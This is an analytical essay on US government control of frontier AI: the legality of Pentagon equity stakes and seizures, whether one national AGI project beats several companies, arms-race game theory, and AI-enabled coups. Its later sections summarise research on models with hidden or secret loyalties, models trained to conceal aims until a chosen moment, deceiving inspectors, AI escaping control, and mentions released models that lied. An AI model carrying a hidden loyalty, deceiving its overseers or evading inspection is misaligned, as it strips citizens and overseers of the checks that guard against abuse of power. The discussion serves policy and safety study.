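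Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, argues that the Pentagon's purchases are probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress for explicit authority to make them, and the Pentagon went ahead without it. To buy shares under the DPA, the president must personally certify an industrial shortfall and notify Congress, which must also approve spending above $50 million. Press found no such notice and no public waiver of the requirements. The Pentagon has also cited its Industrial Base Fund, but in December 2025 Congress listed the permitted uses of that money, and buying shares was not among them. Lawfare had read the DPA more generously a year earlier, though it gave less attention to these procedures.

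At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, asked the Pentagon for the legal basis of the stakes and noted that the DPA does not mention equity. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said that the department's lawyers had worked on a justification. The Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, asked when it would arrive, but Cadenazzi gave no date.

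Courts may never hear the question, because a company that has agreed to sell shares to the government is unlikely to sue. Press thinks a competitor might be able to sue if the Pentagon bought goods from a company it partly owned. OpenAI's rivals could try this if the government took shares in OpenAI and then chose its models for a military contract.

Congress has begun to set rules for these investments. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate panel proposed limits, an oversight board and regular briefings. Under the defence bill that the Senate later passed, only one office could buy shares, with caps on the amounts and restrictions on the industries. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) reported that the bill's future was uncertain in mid-November. Democrats will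 control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to investigate the Pentagon's investments.

Buying a whole company would be harder. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may acquire a corporation to act on its behalf only if a law specifically authorises it. The government would also need the money. The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That could pay for very large data centres, but is less than five per cent of the price of a trillion-dollar company.

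### A seizure without Congress, and with it

Suppose a president believes that China is about to steal an American AI developer's model weights, and orders the Commerce Department to take possession of the developer's data centres and copy the weights to military computers. Congress has passed no law on the subject. The developer and any cloud company that owns the data centres ask a federal court to stop the order.

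The government's lawyers would look for a statute that authorised the seizure, since a president is in the strongest legal position when acting with Congress's support. If the court decided that neither the DPA nor IEEPA allowed the seizure, it would have to decide whether Congress had been silent on such seizures or had refused to authorise them. The developer would argue that Congress had refused, because it once gave presidents a power to requisition property and then took it away in 1953. The government would reply that Congress was not thinking of model weights at the time, and that letting a power expire is different from forbidding its use.

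The developer has the better argument because the facts closely resemble those of the steel case. But a president acting during a war, or after an actual theft, would have a stronger claim than Truman had in a dispute over wages. Jackson expected cases in the zone of twilight to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on legal theory.

Acting quickly would favour the government. A judge can order officials to return a steel mill or model weights, but cannot easily check that they have deleted every copy of the weights. To prevent copying, the developer would need a court order before officials began, and it might get no warning.

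If Congress first passes an act authorising the seizure, the president's power is at its maximum. A court could stop the seizure only if it thought that the whole federal government lacked the power, which is unlikely given how broadly courts read Congress's powers over commerce and defence. The developer would be left to argue mostly about price. Congress could attach conditions to the act, such as an expiry date, an inspector general or a ban on using the models for domestic surveillance.

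Such an act would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and a Republican president would need Democratic votes in both chambers from January 2027. But the same obstacles protect powers that presidents already have. Congress can withhold a new power by doing nothing, but to revoke an existing one it must pass a law that the president will sign, or override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

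### Who would pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the clause can protect trade secrets, which would probably include secret model weights. Ackerman's proposal to pay the owners of AI companies nothing would therefore be unconstitutional unless courts changed their reading of the clause.

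Compensating the owners of a developer worth a trillion dollars would cost nearly as much as the $1.1 trillion that the administration requested in regular defence funding for 2027. Officials may spend only money that Congress has appropriated. Justice William Douglas reasoned in his concurring opinion in the steel case that, because a seizure requires compensation and only Congress can pay it, only Congress can authorise a seizure or make it lawful afterwards.

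Douglas's argument is weaker today because Congress has, since 1956, maintained a standing fund that pays court judgments against the government without a new vote. Owners who won compensation might therefore not have to wait for Congress. But a trillion-dollar award would be far larger than any the fund has paid, and Congress could change the fund's rules before the award was paid.

The clause is also a poor way to stop a seizure in progress, because the government can usually take property first and pay later, after a long argument about its value. That argument would be especially difficult if officials had only copied the weights and left the company with its own copy.

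### Asking instead of ordering

Legal doubts like these give the government a reason to ask for cooperation when it can. An executive order instructs officials, and it can bind a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 avoids this problem because its 30-day early access is voluntary and it creates no licensing requirement.

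According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the classified benchmarks, and the government promises in the order to protect any trade secrets the developer shares. Officials may help choose the outside partners who also get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences. The Treasury leads a separate clearinghouse where agencies and AI companies work together to find and fix security flaws.

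A voluntary scheme leaves little for a court to review, and the president did not need a vote in Congress to create this one. It can still become hard to refuse. WilmerHale expects that some of its provisions may be added to procurement standards and contracts, and a developer that wanted government customers would then have to accept them.

### What a seizure would not capture

Even if the government won every legal challenge to a takeover, it could still gain less than it wanted. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that much of what makes such a company successful is unwritten. There is no reliable recipe for training a leading model. Experiments succeed or fail for reasons that staff cannot fully explain, and the judgement of a few researchers can decide whether a company leads or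 falls behind. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, but by early 2026 it had still not caught up with those companies.

A Defense Production Act order binds the company but does not oblige its employees to stay, and California does not enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. Many senior researchers are already rich, and some chose their employer for moral reasons, so money may not keep them.

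jhallard imagines a government that forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important people resign within a month. Investors start to worry about political interference, and the company struggles to raise money for the computers it has promised to buy. The government rescues it and gains control, but by then the best models come from somewhere else. The scenario is invented, and each step makes the next one worse. A real company might stop the decline at several points.

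The scenario also requires other companies for researchers to join. If the government took over every American developer at once, researchers who wanted to keep working on frontier AI would have to work for it or move abroad. A seized model would also keep running after the people who made it resigned. jhallard accepts that the military can often manage with a slightly outdated model, and a leader who wanted to monitor political opponents probably could too.

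Unwritten knowledge matters most while people still do the research. AGI could by definition do nearly all of that work, so a government that seized it would have much less reason to fear researchers resigning.

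## Would one government project be safer than several companies?

A single government project would end the commercial race among American AI developers and could probably guard its model weights better than they do. It would also concentrate power, and it might draw China into a race that China has not clearly joined. People who have studied the question disagree about whether one project would be safer overall, mostly because some worry more about AI escaping human control and others worry more that the people who control it will abuse their power.

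The fullest comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note that the research group Forethought published to start a discussion. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would change if the government merged the existing developers or shut down all but the leading one. They don't count strict licensing as centralisation, because several organisations would still train their own models. They also assume that only the United States and China could build AGI soon, so "Western" in practice means American.

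### Competition among American developers

A single project attracts people who want to restrain AI because it could pause without losing ground to a domestic rival. One commenter on the analysis thought this would be an important advantage if developers saw early signs of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from them.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the safety gain from a single project to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies at once. Competition can also make AI safer. Companies examine their rivals' models for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and have a reason to build safer models if customers want them and can tell which models are safer.

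So far, customers have not rewarded safety as much as hoped. Another reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the reader, used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against his view, though he doubted an ordinary government project would do much better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects would probably be better than one, but also that two would be better than six. The United States has five major developers, so on Davidson's view some consolidation might help even if a monopoly would not.

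### The lead over China

A country with a long lead can slow down at a dangerous moment without losing the race. Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly on this basis, saying the United States could "cash in" some of its lead to spend more time on safety. If pooling all the companies' computers made American development faster, centralisation could lengthen the lead and make the race less intense.

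But several things could shorten the lead. China might centralise its own developers in response, perhaps more quickly. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A merged project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas.

An example with invented numbers shows why centralising could either lengthen or shorten the United States' lead. Suppose the country is six months ahead when it centralises. Pooled computing adds three months to the lead. The merger takes away two, because researchers resign and teams have to learn each other's systems. China's response takes away another two. The lead is now 6 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 5 months, a month shorter than before. If the merger had taken away only half a month, the lead would have grown to six and a half. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities,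 and small changes in them can determine whether the lead grows or shrinks.

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that little would be lost in the merger. As Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, the US government started the atomic bomb project, ran it throughout and understood the science. An AGI project would take over work that private companies began and understand better than officials do. Readers of the Forethought analysis also disagreed about why progress on nuclear fusion had been slow. Some blamed decades of government money going to one type of large reactor, while others thought the necessary magnets and electronics did not exist yet.

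Another reader observed that a developer's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. If several companies make these decisions differently, the best of them will probably do better than a single project picked in advance.

People who want AI to develop more slowly may welcome the bureaucracy. One commenter thought that centralisation would "massively slow down" progress and that the analysis had missed the most important consideration. Davidson accepted that a delay could leave more time for safety research, but he did not want one that made the project less competent in general. Bureaucracy that delays the purchase of computers, for example, may also delay the approval of safety tests.

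How strongly China would respond to an American national project depends partly on whether it is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has even allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They think much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in it. They could be wrong, since a secret Chinese programme would leave less public evidence. But if they are right, an American national project could prompt China to start racing.

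Even a longer lead would improve safety only if a government that had centralised in order to beat China was willing to slow down.

### Theft of model weights

The security case for a government project is strong if the main threat is theft by criminals or small states. One project has fewer systems to protect than five companies, and it could use the government's best defences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares private companies, a national project and a project shared among American allies, and suggests that the national project may be the most secure because it can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and computers.

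A reader of the Forethought analysis illustrated the security advantage of a single project with made-up probabilities. Suppose spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three companies, the spies must divide their effort, and their chance against each falls to 33 per cent. They need to succeed only once, so their overall chance is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the models equally valuable. If all the companies had the same weakness, or if one was far ahead, having three would make less difference.

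Davidson and Hadshar reply that a single project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner, because China would take it as proof that the United States considered AGI decisive. The project might also be very large. If the government replaced three companies of 100 people each with a project of 1,000, there would be more people to bribe or blackmail. They also expect that the government could protect between two and five projects nearly as well as one. On a common five-level security scale, a developer at the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that most estimates put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and they think reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

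Better security could still give the single project a longer expected lead in the invented example. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that China steals the companies' weights and wipes out their six-month lead. Their expected lead is then three months. If a single project with a five-month lead reduced that chance to 20 per cent, its expected lead would be four months. But if the project provoked China into trying harder and the chance stayed at 50 per cent, its expected lead would be only two and a half months.

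The researchers therefore expect centralisation to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the most skill and the strongest reason to steal dangerous models.

### Concentration of power

Without competing developers, it would be easier to give an AI secret loyalties, which are hidden biases towards the interests of a small group. Competitors employ people who can recognise such biases, and would gain by exposing them in a rival's model. Competition also pushes companies to sell good models soon and cheaply. A monopoly could sell weaker ones at high prices and keep the best for itself, leaving legislators, journalists and other companies with worse tools than the state. A single project would probably also have closer ties to the White House than any of five companies could, since there is only one president.

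The government could design the project to reduce these dangers, for example by letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians and invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be weaker than real competition. Competition deters a company from withholding its best models because its customers would go to rivals, but nothing similar would deter a government from breaking its own policy of sharing models.

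Other considerations suggest that the difference would be smaller. A fierce race between companies gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the internal checks that might uncover a secret loyalty. The government also already has great power over private developers, which it used when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Leicht believes that officials did not seriously consider the effect on American allies. If foreigners can lose access so easily when several companies exist, a single project would make their position only somewhat worse.

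### The verdict and the case against it

Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether centralisation would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralisation would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power, and the other effects seem too small or too uncertain to outweigh this. Forethought notes that this could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain private companies, if only a single project could be secure enough, or if China is unable to speed up. It also suggests that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. A government that could run one project well could probably also regulate several, so it is hard to recommend centralisation as a cure for bad regulation.

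Several readers thought the analysis underrated the risk that AI itself would take over. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous balls, and gave a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe per project as an example. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 14 per cent with three projects and 26 per cent with six. The reader thought that a well-behaved AI built a few months earlier might not help much, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it.

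Davidson answered that one good developer might save the rest. It could find a reliable way to align AI, that is, make it act as its developers intend, and share the method. Or it could show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would alarm regulators and other companies. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Both the calculation and Davidson's answer assume that the projects differ. If all developers use similar methods, they will tend to fail together. Extra projects would then add less risk than the calculation implies, but they would also be less likely to find a solution the others had missed.

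The disagreement depends heavily on how likely people think an AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project. One reader did not want the Defense Department to control humanity's future, but preferred control by almost any group of humans to AI that nobody controlled. Davidson and Hadshar do not find this obvious, since they think some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. They add that a single project might increase the risk of a takeover if it intensified the race with China.

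### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons given for a national race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race believe, like Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. To be decisive, that advantage would have to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. Supporters also believe that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both beliefs for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions.

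The first is that a race could cause a war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. This danger would not arise if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres and their power supply would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety. Good security would keep China from stealing the weights and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

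The race would also make it more likely that humans lose control of the AI. For one country to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would have to improve so fast that rivals could not catch up or interfere. Researchers would then have very little time to adapt their control methods to each new system. Losing control would be catastrophic, because an AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its own country's.

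Finally, the few people in charge of such an AI would have the same advantage over everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely, even if the United States won the race and the AI did exactly what its operators wanted. A coup could end the liberal democracy that the United States had raced to protect from China.

They infer that neither country should want to race if it can trust the other not to, and illustrate this with a simple game. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 2, since it still faces the dangers of its own project, and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one ninth,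 or about 11 per cent. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

The conclusion depends on giving a low value to racing while the rival holds back. If that outcome were worth 9 points, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman admit that fear can make racing rational. A government might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it thought there was otherwise a 20 per cent chance of China building one.

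Inspections may also be harder than they expect. They argue that huge data centres are easy to see and that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that companies develop AI in commercial clouds, where it is very hard for outsiders to monitor their work. A single government project at its own sites would be easier to tell apart from civilian work, so centralisation might make an agreement easier to check while also making other countries more afraid.

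### Does the argument need a decisive advantage?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete dominance. They imagine AI improving through a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a decisive advantage requires a very long lead. Long leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal weights, sabotage data centres or learn from published models. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, and the factories that make them take time to build. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

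If these doubts are right, the strongest reason for racing disappears. A country would still have to avoid falling far behind, but it could do that by following the leader closely.

However, the scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give to each outcome do not fully support their advice. A country gets 3 points if it races alone or if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. With those scores, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, which they defend at length, that racing makes the rival more likely to race, while threats and agreements can make it less likely.

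The three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* depend to different degrees on a decisive advantage. The risk of war depends on what governments believe about that advantage, right or wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over a research programme that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think it might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

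Loss of control becomes less likely if AI improves slowly, since researchers have more time to find faults. The risk remains because developers in a race can still gain an advantage by skipping tests, and an AI could do great harm even if it couldn't defeat every army on Earth.

The danger to democracy requires the least AI capability. A government that could never disarm China might still use AI to dominate its own citizens, who have no nuclear weapons and whose phones, bank accounts and jobs are within its reach. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government's power at home would follow from its power abroad, but power at home is easier to get. Their warning about democracy could therefore be correct even if their assumption about military advantage is false.

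### Secrecy

A project meant to beat China would have to hide much of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He thinks it would leave a small group to judge whether the AI was under control, without help from most of the scientists who could find its mistakes. Secrecy would also let that group decide what the AI was for before anyone else knew it existed.

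The shortage of qualified people makes the first problem worse. One reader of the Forethought analysis guessed that fewer than 500 people, and possibly none, could check a technical argument that an advanced AI was aligned. A classified project could use only those with security clearance who agreed to work for it. They would also share an employer, a deadline and an incentive to believe that the project was going well.

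The second problem affects the whole public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people cannot debate a technology they have not heard of, and that laws and institutions adapt slowly. More powerful models may speed up research on keeping AI under control, but a secret breakthrough does not help a legislature pass laws faster.

Supporters of secrecy have a serious reply, which is that without it a foreign power could get hold of an American model's weights. This happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the race that follows to illustrate how competition weakens safety. But a developer can protect its weights and its most valuable methods while publishing what its models can do, how they performed in safety tests and who may give them orders. A foreign government would mainly learn from these reports how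 far ahead the Americans were. That could increase its fear, or reduce it if it had been imagining something worse.

Private companies are not open either, and most of what the public knows about their unreleased models has come from staff talking to reporters. But an employee who reveals a company's secrets may lose a job or face a lawsuit, while one who reveals classified information can go to prison.

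### The state as its own regulator

When a company builds a dangerous model, officials can stop it without admitting any failure of their own. If the government builds it, officials might have to tell the president that a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars is unsafe, and the project's leaders could answer that any delay would help China. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless government project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

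The United States has combined these roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947, made nuclear weapons and later both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. After years of complaints that it was too lenient with the industry it promoted, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave civilian safety to a separate commission. The weapons plants stayed under the control of the agencies that ran them. In 1989 the FBI raided one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. One part of the executive had checked another, but only after the plant had operated for almost four decades.

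A secret AGI project would resemble the weapons plants more than the civilian reactors. It would also need inspectors with rare skills, and the government has not always kept people who have them. Rendall and colleagues report that a drive to cut the federal workforce in early 2025 targeted all recently hired or promoted staff still on probation, a group that included most of the government's AI experts, among them those working on safety.

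Keeping AI companies private reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it. A government that owns a tenth of a developer loses money when its regulators delay a model, and a government that relies on a developer for military software may not want to know about faults in the developer's models.

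## Could a leader use AI to rule without the cooperation of officials and soldiers?

A leader probably couldn't do this with the AI that governments use today, because soldiers still do most of the fighting and officials still carry out most orders. But AI that could do nearly all of this work would weaken one of the oldest limits on rulers, their need for many people to obey them. How much depends on how quickly armed forces and agencies hand work over to AI, and on whose orders the AI follows.

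### Why rulers need people to obey them

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, applies this to AI in *These Parchment Barriers*. He points out that a state has always needed soldiers and police to use force, a bureaucracy to run the country, and taxpayers to fund both. Autonomous machines could supply the force, AI could run much of the bureaucracy, and data centres could produce the revenue. A government might then no longer need to bargain with the rest of society.

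The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders.
2. Some of those people will refuse orders they think unlawful, and rulers hold back because they expect this.
3. AI will be able to do these people's work, including the physical part.
4. Governments will replace enough of them with AI.
5. The AI will obey the leader where people would have refused.

It is well established that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. The need for their cooperation restrains leaders in some places but not in others. South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. But soldiers have often helped to overthrow governments. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful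 coups between 1950 and 2010.

In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson explains why soldiers behave so differently, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis they back whoever they expect the others to back. A plotter with a tenth of the army can win if the rest believe the outcome is already decided. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, which keeps most of them loyal. A machine trained to obey one person would do so regardless of what other soldiers thought.

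The last three steps are forecasts. AI already does a great deal of intellectual work, but robots are further behind. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that the cost could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. Robots would also have to become much more capable before they could replace soldiers. The fifth step depends on how people train the AI, since AI is not inherently loyal to a president.

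### What armed forces hand over to AI today

Armed forces now use AI in combat operations, mostly for advice. Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in the fighting with Iran. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) cites the Pentagon's official strategy for adopting AI faster.

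IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes tools that process large volumes of data and recommend actions to commanders at every level. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) found that at the start of 2025 AI was not replacing military personnel, though they were working with it more often. This suggests that the fourth step had barely begun by then.

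But people can lose much of their power to refuse orders before anyone replaces them, if they have too little time to judge whether an order is lawful. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports of targeting decisions that took as little as 20 seconds, in which the human did little more than confirm that the target was a man.

Armies also have military reasons to automate further. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, predicts that sensors, autonomous systems and networked operations will make combat so fast that waiting for human decisions will badly reduce performance. An army that removed those decisions to win a foreign war would also have fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order at home.

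None of this shows that AI would help a president act against Americans. Choosing targets abroad is very different from arresting legislators, and a president would still need people to make the arrests.

### AI loyal to an office-holder

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI far more capable than today's. It would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and could control robots. They identify three ways such AI could make a coup easier. The most direct is for an institution to replace its staff with AI that obeys only the person in charge, which they call singular loyalty.

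A head of state or a senior commander would be best placed to do this. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy AI-controlled robots because war seems likely. The president argues that the robots must obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which should come first, so the robots sometimes obey him when his orders are illegal. The president need not have planned a coup when he asked for the robots' obedience.

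A leader could use AI to rule without the cooperation of officials and soldiers, because leaders have real authority and a demand for obedient machines can sound reasonable. It is also hard to write rules for a constitutional crisis in which the authorities disagree about what is lawful. The AI would have to refuse orders often enough to be safe at home, but not so often that it was useless in a war.

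AI systems loyal to a single leader would defeat the checks inside the executive, which depend on people who can refuse orders. They would also weaken strikes, because the government could use them to replace the strikers. In civilian agencies, cheap AI labour could let a leader use existing legal powers that governments rarely use because they lack staff, for example by strictly enforcing minor rules against political opponents.

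The leader would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson thinks it might be enough if a tenth of the military systems were loyal to the leader and the rest did nothing in a confusing crisis. He also thinks current American law might allow the military to program robots to follow only the president's instructions. According to Forethought, the main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that officials could rescind at any time.

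Nationalisation would increase this danger somewhat, because a private developer can refuse to train a model that obeys one person, while the head of a government project would have to defy a superior to do so. But the difference may be small. Davidson thinks that a few private companies would have little bargaining power against a president who demanded AI without safeguards, and a president might need only one company willing to supply it.

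### Hidden loyalties

Even an institution that refused to build openly obedient AI might end up with models secretly loyal to someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leader of an AI developer is most likely to arrange this, although a senior employee, an official or a foreign government might also try.

Today many employees work on each leading model, and secretly changing its loyalties would take a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. They would be less likely to notice if AI took over most of the research. A chief executive could then give the work to AI systems that obeyed only him, and those systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the models they built. Years later the armed forces might buy a descendant of those models without knowing about its hidden loyalty.

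Laws, contracts and a carefully designed chain of command do little good if the AI only pretends to follow them. Such an AI would also defeat the checks that rely on inspection. Militaries test the systems they buy, but a developer far ahead of everyone else might be the only organisation with the skill to detect the pretence.

Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. But in April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors described the deception that developers could train into AI as basic and easy to discover. Methods of detection are improving too, so they do not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. They worry that inspectors may have weaker AI than the developer, or may not see enough of the model and its training data.

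Davidson has since pointed out another obstacle. A general-purpose model would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems, because it would not control every drone and vehicle itself. These systems would interact in complicated ways, and enough of them would have to remain under the plotter's control. Military engineers already look for Chinese sabotage and might notice the tampering. Davidson says this could turn out to be too difficult. A plotter would also have to trust that the AI was loyal to him and had no aims of its own.

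Nationalisation would move the opportunity to seize power from company leaders to whoever ran the government project. In the study's invented example, the project's director replaces his researchers with obedient AI and makes later systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation can detect this, because the government has centralised the necessary expertise in his project. He then uses military robots to depose the president. A president who wanted a single project would therefore have a selfish reason to let outsiders inspect it.

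### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group would not need AI throughout the army if it alone could use the most capable models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow, as fewer developers may be able to afford the largest models and fewer people within each developer may be allowed to use them without restrictions. Executives, presidents and generals could demand unrestricted access for themselves, citing productivity or national security.

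The study gives a rough estimate of the advantage. If AI could do as much with a given amount of computing as the human brain does, a leading developer could perhaps run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work all 168 hours of the week, about five times as long as a person does, so the developer would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency, but a thousandth as much labour would still be equivalent to millions of experts.

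A president could use such a workforce for election strategy, propaganda, surveillance and finding legal loopholes. Davidson compares this with Venezuela, where a long struggle between the executive and its opponents ended in authoritarian rule. The opponents had some successes, and at one point the future president was in jail. If only one side of such a struggle had expert AI, the other would find it harder to keep up. A company leader could gain a similar advantage, and a few officers might use superior hacking abilities to disrupt the rest of the armed forces.

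This would defeat checks that depend on institutions having roughly comparable abilities. A court can strike down an unlawful order only if someone spots the problem and brings a case, and legislators cannot ask useful questions about a plan they do not understand.

Access to AI has already been restricted on a small scale. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems.

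The following month, a first-time contributor argued in the forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* that such models reduce the number of people a plotter needs to cause serious disruption. The contributor approved of giving defenders access first but disliked that a private company decided who counted as a defender. One reader replied that the longer a company kept such a model to itself, the more others would try to seize or infiltrate it. The reader also doubted that clever software attacks were usually decisive, since skilled young people can already break into important systems with ordinary tools.

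I think Mythos is good evidence that developers will restrict access to their strongest models, and that they may have sound reasons to. It is much weaker evidence that AI could enable a coup, because the study's scenario of a coup by hacking requires an army that has already deployed large numbers of fully autonomous weapons.

Nationalisation would probably worsen exclusive access more than the other two dangers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think centralisation could give one project a lead of many years, and the head of government would have a strong claim to use its best models. The US government's voluntary 30 days of early access matter little while progress is gradual, but they could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself quickly.

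Davidson still prefers several regulated developers, but he thinks current restraints are so poor that even a single project could reduce the risk of a coup if its designers made that an explicit aim.

### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody cancelled an election or sent in troops. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described a future United States that still holds elections. In this scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever promises the best government payments. A few rich people decide foreign policy, what to invest in and much of what the public hears, and voters accept this because they are getting richer.

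She expects several changes to reinforce one another. People lose bargaining power when employers no longer need their labour. Wealth turns into power faster, because a billionaire can buy more computers and run more AI workers without recruiting anyone. Events also move too fast for people to follow without AI filters, which may be biased. Governments could depend less on taxing citizens and more on revenue from AI, as some oil-rich states rely on oil revenue and largely ignore their people.

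Hadshar argues that people might fail to unite to stop this, even though almost everyone would lose from it, including many who are powerful now. They might not notice in time, or might be busy with a war or mass unemployment. It may be hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power. Returns on capital could also make many of today's elite richer and less inclined to resist.

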